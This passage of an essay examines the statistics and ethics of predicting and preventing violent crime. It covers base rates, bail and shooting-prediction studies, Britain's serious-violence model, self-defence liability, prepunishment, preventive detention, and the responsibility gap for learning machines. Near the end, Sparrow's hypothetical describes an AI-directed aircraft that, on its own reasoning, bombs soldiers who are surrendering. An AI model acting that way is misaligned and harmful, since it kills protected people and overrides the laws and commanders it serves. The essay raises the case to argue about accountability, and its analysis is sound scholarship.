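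Much of the available information comes from the police, who do not watch everyone equally. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, point out that there are figures on who gets arrested, but no reliable figures on who commits crimes. A murder is harder to overlook than a drug deal, but tools forecast violence largely from records of earlier and lesser offences, which depend heavily on how intensively people are policed.

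Pollanen models the effect with two groups, one lightly policed and one heavily policed, in which 3 percent of people will offend. The tool counts ten yes-or-no risk markers, such as earlier arrests, and flags anyone who has enough of them. Future offenders are equally likely to have the markers in both groups. Among people who will not offend, each marker turns up in 15 percent of the lightly policed group and 35 percent of the heavily policed one. The tool flags 62.4 percent of future offenders in both groups, but it also flags 1.1 percent of the people who will not offend in the lightly policed group and 14.8 percent in the heavily policed one. As a result, 64 percent of the people flagged in the lightly policed group will offend, compared with 11 percent in the heavily policed group.

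The gap is so large because small differences in how common each marker is compound. Few harmless people have enough markers by chance to be flagged, but if each marker is modestly more common in one group, a much larger share of that group's harmless members will be. In the model, the ratio between the groups' false-alarm rates grows exponentially with the number of markers.

The numbers are only an illustration, and the lightly policed group's likelihood ratio of 57 is far higher than Pollanen finds in real tools. If heavier policing also gives future offenders more markers, the gap in reliability narrows, from about sixfold to fivefold in his example. The Broward County data fit this pattern but don't prove its cause. Black defendants there had on average 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants, and 2.9 times the rate of false alarms for violence.

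### New York and Chicago

The best-known evidence that a machine can outdo officials at this kind of prediction comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on defendants whom judges had released. They then had to estimate how it would have done in the judges' place, although nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if free.

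The researchers got around this problem by using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, and that some judges release more people than others. They started with the defendants released by lenient judges, counted those the model ranked riskiest as jailed until the total matched a strict judge's, and compared the results with the strict judge's. They estimated that using the model could cut failures by up to about 25 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42 percent fewer people with no more failures. "Failure" mainly meant not turning up in court, the only risk that New York law let judges consider.

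No judge used the model in this simulation, and the results may be less impressive when judges do get a score. Pollanen cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson which found that introducing the Public Safety Assessment, the most widely adopted modern American tool, had little effect on how many people judges detained. New York's bail rules also changed in 2020, when the state ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies.

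In 2013, Chicago's police piloted a Strategic Subject List of 426 people whom a model rated as most likely to be involved in a shooting, partly because police had arrested them alongside people who were later murdered. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND Corporation evaluation of the pilot, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and examined the trend in the city's homicides. The list did not measurably reduce murders. The people on it were no less likely to be shot, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had received little guidance on how to help the people named, and some may have used the list to look for suspects. Later versions scored several hundred thousand people before the police dropped the programme in 2019.

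In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) used police records of about 644,000 people to predict who in Chicago would be *shot* within 18 months. Of the 500 people at highest predicted risk, 13 percent were shot, about 130 times the rate for the average resident. This result is much stronger than Pollanen's range would suggest, largely because it covers only the very top of a long ranking. Those 500 people made up only a small fraction of the city's shooting victims.

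Mistakes also do much less harm when a city predicts victims than when it predicts killers. About 435 of the 500 were not shot. If the city had offered all 500 a job and counselling, those 435 would have received help they needed less urgently. If it had detained 500 predicted killers on equally good evidence, it would have jailed about 435 people who would not have killed anyone.

### Britain's homicide prediction project

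Statewatch describes the British project as an attempt to profile people as future murderers. The group says Greater Manchester Police supplied information about suspects, victims, witnesses and missing people. In its documents, the ministry expected "health markers", including records of addiction, self-harm and disability, to have significant predictive power, and it mentioned "future operationalisation". Computer Weekly reports that the data-sharing agreement also covered the age at which a person first became a victim of crime.

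The Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), a letter to Statewatch, describes a pilot for research only that would not affect anyone's path through the justice system. According to the letter, everyone in the study had at least one conviction before 2015, the police data concerned only those people, and the ministry had no plans to give predictions to the police. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a convicted person can also have been a victim or a witness. They do differ on where the work might lead. Desmarais, in *Can governments stop killings before they happen?*, compares the promise of research only with the ministry's data protection assessment, which planned a final report that would discuss operational use.

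The promised report, *Risk of serious violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 16 December 2025. It covers 274,811 people in England and Wales who had a conviction and a completed risk assessment before 1 January 2015. It uses more than 1,500 variables about them from prison, probation and police records, and records who was convicted of serious violence over the next nine years. It excludes people who died, were deported or spent at least 90 percent of that time in custody.

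The model predicts non-sexual violence that causes death or serious harm, not murder specifically, despite the project's original name. In the group studied, 4.2 percent committed such an offence. The best model was right about one time in five when it flagged a man and about one time in fifteen when it flagged a woman. The figures for men imply a likelihood ratio of about 5, which is within the range Pollanen gives for American tools.

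The model for men was also 93.5 percent accurate on people it had not seen before, but overall accuracy is close to meaningless for a rare crime. Only 4.5 percent of the men offended, so a tool that flagged nobody would have been right about 95.5 percent of them.

Some of the findings bear on Statewatch's fears. Health information was a weak predictor, and no health variable ranked among the hundred best predictors for men. Violence in prison was a much stronger predictor. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later. Adding local police data did not improve the ministry's model, but this was a weak test because the police records covered less than 9 percent of the group.

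Setchi and colleagues also looked for racial bias and found similar false-alarm rates across ethnic groups after adjusting for differences in offending rates and the other variables. But if heavier policing gives one group longer criminal records, adjusting for those records could hide the effect that Pollanen describes.

Setchi and colleagues say that the work is research and changes no current practice, and that nobody can predict such offences with high certainty. But they recommend adding prison behaviour to the scores that probation staff already use, and encourage police forces to build their own tools for people with convictions, with safeguards against bias. Statewatch was therefore right to expect that the research might shape later tools, though it contains no sign of a plan to arrest people because of a score.

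Even a perfect tool for scoring people on probation would miss most murders. England and Wales have about 600 homicides a year. Serious further offences notified to the Probation Service in 2022–23 had led to 60 murder convictions by September 2024. The two figures are not quite comparable, because homicide includes manslaughter and some cases were still open, but they suggest that most killers are not on probation when they kill. Covering the rest would mean scoring many more people, a much smaller share of whom would go on to kill.

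### What the police plan to do

British police have shown more interest than the ministry in acting on predictions. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* reports that Andy Marsh, the chief executive of the College of Policing, proposed aiming predictive tools at 1,000 sexual offenders to "take the battle to those individuals". According to Observador, he wants the men to be the ones who are afraid. Since they have offended before, they should be far more likely than the general population to attack someone. But even a weak tool can rank offenders and pick out the top 1,000, so no one can tell from that number alone how many of them would attack someone again.

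The government is also spending £4 million on an interactive map, due by 2030, that would predict where knife crime and other offences will happen. If a prediction is wrong, an officer may be sent to a quiet street, which is much less harmful than detaining an innocent man. But the error can reinforce itself if officers make more arrests wherever they are sent and those arrests are then used to update the map.

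Key4biz's *UK, l’AI per prevedere e prevenire la criminalità minorile* describes another plan, announced by the Ministry of Justice in February 2026, to combine health, school, welfare and police records and alert schools, doctors, social workers and police to children at risk of offending. The stated aim is early support, and the ministry has appointed a panel of experts to examine the ethics and the law. Even a striking risk factor can be a weak predictor. According to the official figures behind the plan, a third of children who have been in care receive a caution before they turn 18, compared with 4 percent of other children. Flagging children because they had been in care would therefore be wrong about two-thirds of them, even when predicting cautions, which are given for offences far less serious than murder.

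Some police AI does not make forecasts. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) describes a national hub, launched in June 2026, that is meant to speed up investigations and paperwork and free up to 3,000 officers. Two earlier tools that forecast serious offending are no longer in use. Philadelphia ran one for people on probation from 2009 to 2017, and police in Durham, in northern England, used another from 2016 to 2021.

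### People face the same arithmetic

Pollanen's derivation applies to human judgment as well as to software. When the base rate is 3 percent, a psychiatrist or probation officer who picks out dangerous people needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half of those picks to be correct.

There is little reason to think that unaided people predict violence better than structured tools do. Setchi and colleagues cite research from more than 30 countries in which such tools predicted violent reoffending better than clinical judgement alone. The advantage is not always large. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that COMPAS is right about 65 percent of the time, roughly as often as people with no expertise in criminal justice. Overwork makes human assessment worse. The Public Accounts Committee's *Probation services pushed to the brink of collapse in England and Wales* reports that practitioners adequately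 assessed the risk of harm in only 28 percent of cases in 2024, down from 60 percent in 2018–19. These figures measure how thorough the assessments were, not how accurate, but careless assessments are unlikely to be more accurate.

The base-rate problem is an objection to confining people because of a forecast, whether a person or a machine makes it, so it is no reason to prefer a probation officer's hunch to a risk score.

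### Counting murders that did not happen

As with Precrime's arrests, nobody can tell whether detaining a particular man prevented a murder or was unnecessary. Detention also distorts the data for later forecasts, because a dangerous man who was detained will be recorded as having done no harm.

A defender of risk tools can object that Pollanen's base rates come from people whom judges released, so the true rate is higher if judges jailed the most dangerous defendants. Pollanen replies that even doubling the base rate from 3 to 6 percent only lowers the required likelihood ratio from 32 to about 16. He also cites a 2018 study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, who used the chance assignment of defendants to strict and lenient judges and found that releasing borderline defendants raised their rate of violent crime by about half a percentage point. At that rate, a court would have to detain about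 200 borderline defendants to prevent one of them from committing a violent crime.

Pollanen then argues that if the detained are much more dangerous than the released, judges are already finding them without the tool, and if they are not, the low base rate applies. This argument seems incomplete because judges might find many dangerous people and still overlook others. The New York study suggests that judges released many defendants whom the model rated as very risky.

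A randomised trial can estimate how many murders an intervention prevents, even though no one can know which people would have killed without it. Researchers choose half of a group of flagged people at random to receive the intervention, then count the killings in both halves. Because the choice was random, a large enough difference is probably due to the intervention. If a programme has too few places for everyone, drawing lots is also a reasonably fair way to fill them.

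A trial would have to be large because few flagged people would kill. Suppose that 3.8 percent of them would, as in the worked case, and that a programme halves this. With about 1,200 people in each group, a trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level, with about 46 killings expected in the group without the programme and 23 in the group with it. If the likelihood ratio were 5, like that of the British model for men, only 0.25 percent of flagged people would kill, and the trial would need about 19,000 people in each group.

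In Chicago, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues made the problem more manageable by counting shootings as well as killings. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (2024), they randomly offered some of 2,456 high-risk men an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy. An algorithm had picked out some of the 2,456, and outreach workers and others had referred the rest. After 20 months, the main measure, an index of serious violence, showed no statistically significant change. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65 percent, but after correcting for testing several outcomes, the researchers could not rule out chance.

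It would be unethical to choose at random whom to imprison for crimes they have not committed. Researchers can instead compare people who happened to get strict judges with people who got lenient ones, since that difference is close to random. A city could also introduce armed machines in randomly chosen districts first. But if a government detains everyone its tool flags, as Dick's Precrime does, no flagged people remain free for comparison.

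### An attack already under way

Detecting an attack is much easier than predicting who will kill. Very few people with a criminal record will murder someone this year, but a large share of people who are pointing a gun at a shopkeeper are about to do serious harm. Pointing a gun at someone can have a likelihood ratio in the thousands as evidence of an attack, because people who are not attacking anyone so rarely do it.

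Even an accurate machine that watches a whole city could raise mostly false alarms, because very few encounters are attacks. Suppose it observes a million encounters a day, one of which is an armed attack, and that it always spots the attack but raises a false alarm once in every 100,000 harmless encounters. It will raise about eleven alarms a day, ten of them false, and if it stuns someone at every alarm, it will stun about ten harmless people for each attacker.

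Here, though, a second check can greatly improve the odds. If another camera or a human operator checks each alarm and is a thousand times more likely to confirm a real attack than a false alarm, confirmation moves the odds that the attack is real from 10 to 1 against to 100 to 1 in favour. The second check has to be independent of the first, since bad light could make a telephone look like a gun to both cameras. A forecast can't be checked this way, because the predicted event has not happened. More data about a man's past can refine the estimate, but much of it will repeat information already used, as the British researchers suspected of their police records.

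Errors also become apparent much sooner. Witnesses can say what each man was doing, so after a few hundred stuns the police will have a good idea of how often the machine is wrong. Setchi and colleagues needed nine years of records to learn how often their forecasts were wrong.

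## May people be stopped, confined or killed for what they have not yet done?

Most people think that a man pointing a gun at a shopkeeper has done something that makes it fair to use force on him, and that a man who only has a high risk score has not. The gunman is also easier to recognise as dangerous, but better forecasts would not remove the moral difference. This difference matters whether an officer or a machine decides, and philosophers have examined it most closely in the ethics of self-defence.

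### When defensive force is fair

Self-defence traditionally has three conditions. The attack must be *imminent*, or about to happen. Force must be *necessary*, meaning that nothing milder would work. It must also be *proportionate*, meaning that the harm it does is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), Victoria has to put up with a slap from Angela if she could stop it only by killing Angela with a flamethrower.

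A defender often has to choose between a mild option that may fail and a harsh one that probably won't. Suppose killing an attacker has a 90 percent chance of saving the victim. Most people would allow the killing if breaking the attacker's arm had only a 10 percent chance of saving the victim, but they may not if it had a 70 percent chance. A defender also seems to break the rule if he deliberately destroys his Taser and then shoots the attacker because he has nothing else. Police who could easily have carried Tasers but chose to carry only guns are in a similar position.

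Imminence is the condition that would most clearly rule out pre-crime, but some philosophers doubt that it matters in itself. Suppose a kidnapper tells his hostage on Monday that he will kill her on Friday, and her only chance to overpower him is on Tuesday. The attack is not imminent on Tuesday, yet few people would tell her to wait. These philosophers treat imminence mainly as a sign that the attack will happen and that there is no time for anything milder. But the kidnapper is a poor model for someone who is merely likely to offend, because he is already holding her captive.

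These conditions limit when and how much force a defender may use. Philosophers use the idea of *liability to defensive harm* to explain why it is fair to use that force on a particular person. He is liable if he has done something that removes his moral complaint against being harmed in defence of others. Liability differs from a *lesser-evil* justification. Suppose an engineer diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and it kills one workman. The workman has done nothing to lose his right to life, so the engineer needs to save many more people than she kills, and somebody probably owes his family compensation. A murderous attacker has lost his complaint against being killed, which explains why an officer may kill one attacker to save one victim. The utilitarian rule set out earlier could not justify this.

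Jeff McMahan and Kimberly Ferzan disagree about what makes a person liable. McMahan thinks a person is liable if she is morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if she is not to blame for it (the *responsibility account*). His best-known example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and will kill a pedestrian unless he blows it up with a grenade. She chose to drive, knowing that cars sometimes kill people, so McMahan thinks it is fairer for her to suffer the harm than for the pedestrian to. On Ferzan's *culpability account*, the driver is not liable, because she did nothing blameworthy.

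In *Culpable Aggression*, Ferzan (2012) holds that a person can become liable to be killed when he forms an intention to kill without justification or excuse, provided that the defender must kill him to avoid being killed. She also includes people who knowingly risk making others believe this about them, such as a prankster who points a realistic toy gun at a stranger. But as McMahan notes, the person must actually be culpable, and a defender's reasonable mistake is not enough. A man whose phone happens to look like a gun is not liable on either account. An officer who shoots him wrongs him, though she may have an excuse.

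### One man at three stages

Suppose a program gives a man called Cole a high risk score for murder. A year later he buys a gun and writes out a plan to shoot his former employer. A week after that, he is in the employer's office, taking aim.

If the only evidence against Cole is his score, he is not liable on either account, because he has formed no intention and created no threat. McMahan's driver knows that driving is risky, but she becomes liable only because her car is about to kill someone. Cole may also know that he is prone to violence, but he has set nothing in motion. The state would need a lesser-evil justification for confining him, which is hard to find. The imaginary tool in the previous section was right too rarely to meet even the utilitarian threshold for detention, and a lesser-evil justification requires a larger margin than the utilitarian one because Cole keeps his right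 not to be confined.

Ferzan argues in *Beyond Crime and Commitment* that someone who begins a course of criminal conduct gives the state a right to stop him, much as an attacker gives his victim a right to fight back. She calls this "liability to preventive interference". On her account, the state has a reason to act once Cole has the gun and the plan. The police could presumably take the gun and restrict his movements, but they could not kill him, since milder measures would be enough. McMahan's account is less clear here because people can dispute whether a plan that Cole may still drop is already a threat. But McMahan holds that a person is liable only to the least harmful means of averting a threat, so he too would rule out killing.

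When Cole takes aim, both accounts allow the police to kill him if nothing milder would save the employer. They would also allow the police to kill several such attackers to save one victim.

If Cole is delusional and believes that his employer is a demon, he is just as dangerous, but neither account makes him liable, because he is neither culpable nor, on most views, morally responsible. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Quong, say that people may give extra weight to their own lives, so the employer may kill Cole in self-defence. A passing officer's own life is not at stake, so on this view she may have to hold back. Judith Jarvis Thomson avoids this result by arguing that anyone who will violate a victim's right not to be killed unless stopped lacks that right himself, even if he is morally innocent. Critics object that on her reasoning a falling stone would violate rights too.

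The dispute matters to anyone who defends strangers, since the police meet delusional attackers as well as wicked ones, and a machine would too. It matters much less if the machine only stuns people. A shock is a small harm compared with a death, so stunning Cole can be justified as the lesser evil, and nobody has to establish first whether he was responsible.

### Punishing a crime before it happens

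Taking Cole's gun prevents a murder without punishing him. The philosopher Christopher New argued in "Time and Punishment" (1992) that the state might also be entitled to *punish* people in advance. Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) retells his example. A motorist named Algy is going to speed at 10:31 tomorrow morning. He offers to pay the fine if Ben, a policeman, gives him the ticket today, but says he will flee the country if Ben waits. Ben writes the ticket with tomorrow's date and cashes Algy's cheque, and the next morning Algy speeds as he said he would. New suggests that we may refrain from punishing people before their crimes only because we can't know the future, not because it would be wrong.

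Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) describes the exchange that followed. Saul Smilansky objected that until Algy speeds, he can still decide not to, and that respect for him as a moral agent requires leaving him this "window of moral opportunity". New replied that if Ben really knows what Algy will do, waiting is "no more than an empty gesture".

In *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, Kaiserman mostly sides with New. He imagines that Algy owns a time machine and could use it to prevent his past speeding, but never will. Nobody would think that this made an ordinary fine unfair. He also doubts that people can deserve things only for what they have already done. A soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission seems to deserve praise before he sets out, but if he backs out at the last minute, many people would say that he never deserved it.

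Even if New is right about Algy, his argument does not justify punishing people on the basis of a risk score, because it depends on Ben's *knowing* that Algy will speed. The British model for serious violence was right about only one in five of the men it flagged, so waiting would have spared the other four punishment for violence they did not commit.

The effect of prepunishment on deterrence should also concern a utilitarian. A man with his finger on the trigger can reason that if the state were going to punish him in advance, it would have done so already. *The consequentialist problem with prepunishment* (2021) argues that the threat of prepunishment therefore does not deter in the usual sense. Kaiserman's analysis is more favourable. Suppose out of every 100 murderers the state could punish 60 afterwards, another 20 only beforehand, and the remaining 20 never. If it punishes people only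 afterwards, someone considering murder faces a 60 percent chance of punishment. If it also punishes the 20 in advance, the chance rises to 80 percent. The man with his finger on the trigger knows he is not among those 20, so he must be one of the other 80, of whom 60 will be punished, and his chance is 75 percent.

That is still higher than 60 percent, but Kaiserman points out that the state could achieve it without punishing anyone early. It could send each of the 20 a letter telling him that it has identified him and won't be able to punish him later. Anyone about to commit murder who had not received a letter would again face a 75 percent chance of punishment. Prepunishment would be a stronger deterrent than the letters only at an earlier stage, such as when people were deciding whether to join a gang.

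### Free will and the chance to change one's mind

In *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007), Smilansky turns his objection into an argument about free will. *Determinism* is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including people's choices. *Compatibilists* believe that people can act freely and be responsible for what they do even if determinism is true. Smilansky asks us to suppose that determinism is true and that the authorities can predict everyone's actions perfectly. A compatibilist must then accept that a man who will commit murder next week will do so freely and deserve punishment. Since the authorities know that he won't change his mind, Smilansky thinks the compatibilist has no principled reason to make them wait until he has killed. He concludes that compatibilism conflicts with ordinary morality.

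Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky's alleged refutation of compatibilism*, answers that the difficulty comes from perfect prediction, not from determinism in particular. Suppose people have a kind of free will that determinism would rule out, but the police have a time machine. The police could travel forward, watch Smith commit a crime, and come back to punish him before he commits it. They would have just as little reason to wait, so people who reject determinism face the same problem as compatibilists.

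Beebee also doubts that common sense is so firmly against punishing people for crimes they have not yet committed. Conspiracy to murder is a crime, and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to prepare an act of terrorism. She thinks many people support such laws because the laws prevent killings, and regard a person's intentions and preparations as evidence of what that person would otherwise do.

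*A compatibilist-friendly rejection of prepunishment* (2010) defends compatibilism by disputing Smilansky's claim that compatibilists cannot simply object to punishing the innocent. *Pre-punishment, communicative theories of punishment, and compatibilism* defends the ordinary view that prepunishment is wrong by treating punishment as communication with the offender, a theory that does not depend on whether determinism is true. Kaiserman doubts that this theory rules out punishing people early, since Algy might come to see that speeding is wrong and sincerely regret that he will still do it when he is late for something.

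Beebee's first answer seems logically right to me, but her second matters more in practice because it concerns laws that states already enforce.

In *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, Greene (2022) develops the point about existing laws with two cases. In one, mutants who can foresee crimes report that John will murder his former wife, and agents arrest him at home for "future murder". In the other, John's friends report the same thing, and detectives follow him and arrest him for attempted murder as he approaches her house with a gun. Greene argues that in both cases the authorities act because of what John would have done if they had not stopped him.

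Much American law on attempts follows the Model Penal Code, a template for state laws. Under the code, a person is guilty of an attempt if he intends the crime and takes a "substantial step" towards it, such as following the victim or lying in wait. He has a defence if he freely and completely gives up the plan. Greene thinks this defence makes sense if the law punishes people for what they would have done, since a man who gives up would not have done it. On another reading, the crime consists of the intention and the step, so a man who gives up has still committed it but should not be punished. Greene finds both readings plausible, so he concludes that some convictions for attempted murder are cases of prepunishment.

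Kaiserman would resist the comparison with preventive work in general. If the police confine a man and the murder never happens, he says, there is no crime for the confinement to punish. But even if Greene is right, the law of attempts gives little support to acting on a score. Cole could be guilty of an attempt once he starts following his employer with the gun. While he only has a high score, he has taken no step toward murder and has no plan that he could abandon.

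### Confining people who might offend

This leaves the question of whether the state may confine someone like Cole without claiming to punish him. Law & Liberty's *The Preventive State* discusses the legal scholar Michael Corrado's view that, in the American tradition, the state may use force to control crime by responsible people only by punishing them or threatening to, however dangerous they are. On this view, preventive detention is for people who are not responsible for what they do.

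Stephen Morse, an American law professor, describes the same division as one between desert and disease. The state may lock people up because they deserve it for a crime, or because a mental disorder makes them dangerous and not responsible. A sane, dangerous man who has committed no crime falls into neither group. Morse thinks the state should generally leave such people free, and objects to stretching medical categories to cover them. He has also explored whether the state could punish some of them for recklessness, since a man who knows he is very likely to hurt someone and does nothing about it may be reckless. This would not cover a man who received a high risk score but did not believe it.

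Ferzan agrees that there is a gap, but criticises legislatures for filling it by criminalising early preparation that deserves little or no punishment. She would replace these offences with preventive interference, which requires the person to have begun something criminal. It therefore applies to Cole when he has a plan, but not when he only has a score.

Alec Walen, another legal philosopher, holds that the state owes responsible adults a presumption that they will obey the law. Someone who commits a serious enough crime can lose this presumption for a time as part of his punishment, and the state may then detain him if he remains dangerous. A criminal record therefore helps to justify detention as well as to predict violence. Walen's theory might permit restrictions on some of the 1,000 sexual offenders whom British police have discussed targeting, but only if losing the presumption was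 a fair part of their punishment. It would not permit detaining a man with a clean record, even if his score were higher than theirs.

Christopher Slobogin is more willing to allow preventive detention. He argues that it can be justified for people who are not deterred by the threat of punishment, such as someone who would attack even if he were sure of a long sentence. He would also require the restriction to be proportionate to the danger, so long confinement would need a much higher probability of serious harm than a brief stop. The state would have to use the least drastic means that works and review each case regularly. His proportionality requirement resembles the utilitarian rule, and present forecasts of murder would probably justify very little restriction under his requirement.

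Supporters of preventive detention often compare it with quarantine, since people accept that a state may isolate the carrier of a deadly disease who has done nothing wrong. The philosopher Gregg Caruso bases his theory of criminal justice on this comparison. According to the review *Criminal Justice As Social Justice*, he rejects punishment for its own sake and holds that the right of self-defence allows a society to separate people who pose threats. The comparison also limits what the state may do. A carrier is not at fault, so the authorities should isolate her in decent conditions, for no longer than necessary, and help her to recover.

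The analogy with quarantine is weak for predicted murderers. A carrier can infect people without choosing to, whereas a murder depends on a decision that the man has not made. Quarantine also usually ends within weeks. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments told people who had been near an infected person to stay at home for up to two weeks, although most of them turned out not to be infected. So people will accept many false alarms when the restriction is short. The British forecasts covered nine years, and few people would accept being quarantined that long on the same evidence.

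Lucia Zedner, a criminal law scholar at Oxford, examines what happens when security becomes the main aim of criminal justice. She describes a shift from responding to crimes towards anticipating them, with the state intervening earlier and against more people. Governments often call the new measures civil or preventive, and so avoid the protections of a criminal trial. Zedner also objects to talk of balancing liberty against security, because the people who gain security are mostly not the people who lose their liberty. Since no society is ever completely secure, there is always a case for further measures.

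A utilitarian can reply that a murder victim loses her liberty too, and much more completely. This is a fair answer to someone who counts only the burdens on suspects, but it does not address Zedner's point about procedure, because people the state confines as a precaution need a fair hearing at least as much as people it accuses of a crime.

### Can a statistic justify force against one person?

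Some philosophers think a score would be the wrong kind of reason to confine Cole even if it were much more accurate. Their standard example comes from L. J. Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. There are no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. A civil court need only find that a claim is more likely true than not, and the probability that he didn't pay is 50.1 percent. Yet it seems unjust to make him pay. If that probability were enough, the organisers could win against all thousand spectators, although 499 had paid.

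David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) explain the injustice partly by *sensitivity*. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. An honest witness's statement that she saw the man climb the fence is sensitive, because she probably would not have made it if he had paid at the gate. The attendance figures are not sensitive, because they would be almost identical if he had paid.

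They think that courts should care about sensitivity because insensitive evidence weakens the incentive to obey the law, not for its own sake. If courts hold spectators liable because of the attendance figures, a man has little reason to pay at the gate, since he will face the same judgment either way. A risk score has a similar fault. If Cole resolves today never to hurt anyone, his score does not change, so a state that confines people with high scores gives him little reason to make that resolution. The fault is smaller when the score depends on things that a person can control, unlike his age. A prisoner who knows that assaulting an officer will raise his score has a reason not to do it.

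Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, doubt that sensitivity explains everything, because police reasonably send officers to busy stations and large events even though they would send them whether or not a crime was going to happen there. They are also not satisfied with the view that predictions fail to respect people's capacity to choose. They compare a tool that predicts reoffending from income and postcode with one that uses stress hormones and heart rate. Both bypass people's decisions, yet many would find the first more troubling.

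They propose a different test: whether the evidence would still be informative in a society without the relevant injustices. They apply it to two systems that send police to the same districts. One predicts crime from past records, and the other uses evenly placed cameras to find suspects after someone reports a violent crime. In many American cities, segregation and a lack of investment have concentrated poverty, and with it crime, in districts where minorities live. Without that history, past crime in a district might be a poor guide to future crime there, so the records fail the test. A camera would still show who was at the scene, so its footage passes.

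By this test, Cole's written plan and the sight of him taking aim are both good evidence. Loi and colleagues think that the predictions of COMPAS, the American tool discussed earlier, mostly fail because they rely on factors such as arrests, address and employment. A tool based on credible threats and the seriousness of the present offence could pass. Evidence that fails the test can still be useful, but the police should be more cautious about using it against people, and the city has an additional reason to use it to help them, for example by paying for street lighting or mediation.

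The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe a society without these injustices. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough, and that people can have it about a camera. A bigger limitation is that the test concerns unfairness between groups and does not explain what is wrong in the rodeo case. Young men would probably commit more violence than old women even in a just society, so age and sex might well pass the test, but it would still be wrong to lock Cole up for being 20 and male. The test is only a filter, as its inventors say, and evidence that passes it may be unacceptable for other reasons.

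Some writers reply to all of these views that every verdict is probabilistic, as Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A jury that believes an eyewitness is relying on a generalisation about how often such witnesses are right, even if nobody puts a number on it. Courts accept that some convictions are mistaken, since otherwise they could never convict anyone. If a witness is right 70 percent of the time and a statistic is right 90 percent of the time, it seems strange to prefer the witness merely because her evidence is about one person.

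This reply makes it hard to argue that statistics can never justify force. But if forecasts and verdicts differ only in degree, a state that wants to imprison people because of forecasts should hold those forecasts to the standard it sets for verdicts, and the British model for serious violence falls far short of that standard. The reply gives much stronger support to using a machine that responds to visible attacks, because a camera backed by an independent second check, as in the earlier example, can give better evidence than many eyewitnesses do.

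## If a machine decides, can anyone be held responsible?

Even a machine that responds only to visible attacks will sometimes kill someone who was not attacking anyone. When a police officer makes that mistake, people can ask what she saw and whether she was careless, and blame her if she was. Some philosophers think that when a machine makes the same mistake, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame.

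*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023) separates easy cases from hard ones in the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). An engineer who programs a weapon to shoot civilians, or an operator who sends it on an unlawful attack, has used a tool to commit a crime and deserves the blame. In the hard cases, a machine does harm even though nobody intended it and nobody was careless. If there is a responsibility gap, it arises in these cases.

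### How learning weakens control

Andreas Matthias named the gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that it is fair to hold someone responsible only for what she controls. Control requires that she know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and anyone who uses it as instructed accepts responsibility for the result. If a lit candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

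Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias also describes a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but cannot predict what the lift will do on a particular afternoon.

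How much control the programmer loses depends on the software. She can read a conventional program line by line and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so she can only test it with examples. In reinforcement learning, the machine improves by trial and error, often while it is in use, so she has to permit its errors. A human supervisor cannot fully make up for this loss of control, because the machine may act too fast for him or have information that he lacks. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

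His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning once in use. A manufacturer can instead train a machine, stop the learning, and test the finished version before selling it. Nobody will fully understand that version either, but at least it will not change after testing. Gelsen, the manufacturer in *Watchbird*, wanted something like this when he objected to the learning circuits.

### Sparrow's argument from just war

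Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against autonomous weapons, which Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls its classic statement. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. There was no malfunction. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom to try when the pilot is a machine. His argument has five premises:

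1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can fairly be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The people who programmed an autonomous weapon cannot fairly be responsible for its choices.
3. Neither can the officer who ordered its use.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. There is nobody else.

It follows that using such weapons is wrong.

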